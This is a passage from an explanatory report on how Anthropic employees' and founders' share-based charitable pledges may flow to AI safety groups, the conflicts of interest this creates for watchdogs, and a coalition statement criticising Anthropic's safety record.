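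Maya can then recommend, say, $500,000 for a group that tests AI models and $500,000 for malaria nets. The rest can stay in the fund for as long as she likes. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year but sets no such minimum for donor-advised funds. She may also ask the fund not to tell a recipient who she is, which matters if the recipient is supposed to evaluate her employer.

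The match adds to the total donated, because Anthropic contributes the extra shares only if the employee gives. Other shareholders bear the cost, since each new share leaves them with a smaller part of the company. According to Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Anthropic has reported a large non-cash expense for its charitable commitments.

### How much will arrive

The value of these gifts changes every trading day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Maya's 80,000 shares would have been worth $8.92 million at the first price and $7.01 million at the second. Estimates of the founders' pledges have changed even more, from about $38 billion early in 2026 to $79 billion in October and $112 billion after the listing. The founders could give the same number of shares in each case, so a fall in the price could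 undo the increase.

A fall in AI shares could also hit the OpenAI Foundation and older donors at the same time. FTX's grantees faced the added risk of having their grants clawed back, which Anthropic's grantees probably won't face. Jeff Kaufman, the donor who used to earn to give at Google, told Transformer in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that nobody should be able to claw back gifts of honestly earned shares, even if the industry collapsed.

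The founders can also change their minds. Anthropic's filing calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and leaves open the amounts, timing and recipients. They could keep the promise without losing control of Anthropic. A founder who kept 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing would still help cast the founders' 50.1% of the vote.

Experts disagree about how quickly such people give. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. David Callahan of Inside Philanthropy warned Transformer that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy. He still expects the founders to keep their promises eventually, since they could hardly spend so much on themselves.

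It is also unclear how much will go to AI risk. Many people at Anthropic have ties to effective altruism, but effective altruist donors also support global health and animal welfare. Amodei has written mostly about inequality when explaining the founders' pledge, and he fears a concentration of wealth that could "break society". At least one founder plans to give to a government savings scheme for American children. Even 5% of the founders' pledges would be $5.6 billion, several times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

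Like Coefficient, Kaufman concluded that if much more money is coming, a donation now is worth more than one later. The argument fails if the money does not come, and a charity that hires because it expects the money would repeat the mistake some of Effective Ventures' projects made with FTX.

### When watchdogs depend on shareholders

Transformer expects the most likely recipients in AI safety to include nonprofits that test AI models, research alignment or develop practical rules for the industry. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that outside bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the policy's rewrite, pointed out the difficulty that many of the company's employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the same nonprofits that might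 review it.

A reviewer who expects to ask such a donor for another $2 million next year may soften a report without being pressured to. If the donor's remaining wealth is in Anthropic shares, a damaging report could also shrink the next gift. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, though he trusts most of Anthropic's employees to give sincerely.

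Transformer asked organisations about their rules. Its own publisher, the Tarbell Center, has one of the strictest, and its main funder is Coefficient.

| Organisation | What it does | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are | Refuses companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions; says it is usually stricter in practice |
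| Tarbell Center | Supports journalism about AI | Refuses companies building frontier AI and, for now, their employees |
| Epoch AI | Measures AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | Research and advocacy | No published policy on gifts from employees |

METR's rule makes sense for its work, because a company might use its findings to decide whether to release a model. But the rule as written appears to allow gifts from an engineer with $50 million in shares, who could have a much larger financial stake in the result than a junior executive at another company. A rule based on how much stock a donor owns would address the conflict more directly than one based on job titles, but it would be harder to apply to anonymous gifts from donor-advised funds.

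A small group that refuses money from AI companies' staff may have to do less work or rely on Coefficient, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic. Epoch's approach brings in more money, and readers can check much of its published data themselves. A group like METR has more reason to refuse such money, because readers cannot as easily check a confidential test of an unreleased model.

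Shareholders could also influence the field by choosing whom to fund. People who stayed at Anthropic long enough to become rich mostly believe that building advanced AI can be worthwhile, so they will probably prefer research that makes AI systems safer to campaigns to halt AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone is weak evidence of that, since Coefficient could doubt that her campaign will work. But if most of the field's money came from Anthropic shareholders with this outlook, groups that favoured a halt would struggle to raise funds however good their arguments were.

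### The statement against Anthropic

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety promises and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

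The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They agree on little else, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside people who want to halt AI development. The statement is therefore hard to dismiss as the work of one faction, but the signatories have no shared view of what Anthropic should do instead. Some have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has advised it.

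Anthropic's answer rests on the race to the top. It argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that people who take the dangers seriously should be among those building it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law requires it to balance shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Amodei has also called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He wants these rules to apply to every leading company, because a company that slowed down alone might just lose the lead to a less careful one.

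The charge about self-improving AI is well supported. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's filing independently, says such AI is the core of the company's business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic can reasonably say that the contradiction is no secret, since its openly stated strategy is to warn about a technology while building it. Whether that strategy is reckless depends on the same unknowns as the charge of acceleration.

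Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its precautions fell behind its models, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Karnofsky defended an approach that gets companies to do more to reduce risk without slowing them down. More companies may adopt rules of that kind, but the original promise was valuable because it could have required Anthropic to give something up. Dropping it weakens the argument that a safety-minded leader will behave differently when competition is fierce.

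The evidence for the lobbying charge is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic worked to weaken safety bills. In October, draft legislation that the company had circulated privately to lawmakers leaked, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI objected. But Anthropic has also backed a California safety law and paid for campaigns in favour of stronger safeguards. That support doesn't disprove the charge, because a company can favour regulation and still press for the version that suits it best.

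The word "safe" in the statement's conclusion is hard to test, because the signatories do not say that any other leading company is safer. They single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company, which is a fair reason to hold it to its own standard. But an investor or new graduate choosing between AI companies would also need to know how the others compare.

Several signatories have taken money from donors discussed in this report. Nate Soares is the president of MIRI, and Lionel Levine received a grant from the FTX Future Fund. Geoffrey Irving signed four months after Coefficient committed $160 million to Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded. Coefficient's main donors had been early investors in Anthropic. So far, such money has not stopped everyone who received it from speaking out. But most of the fortune made at Anthropic has yet to reach any charity, and nonprofits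 will find it harder to choose whether to speak out when Anthropic's employees can give freely in 2027.
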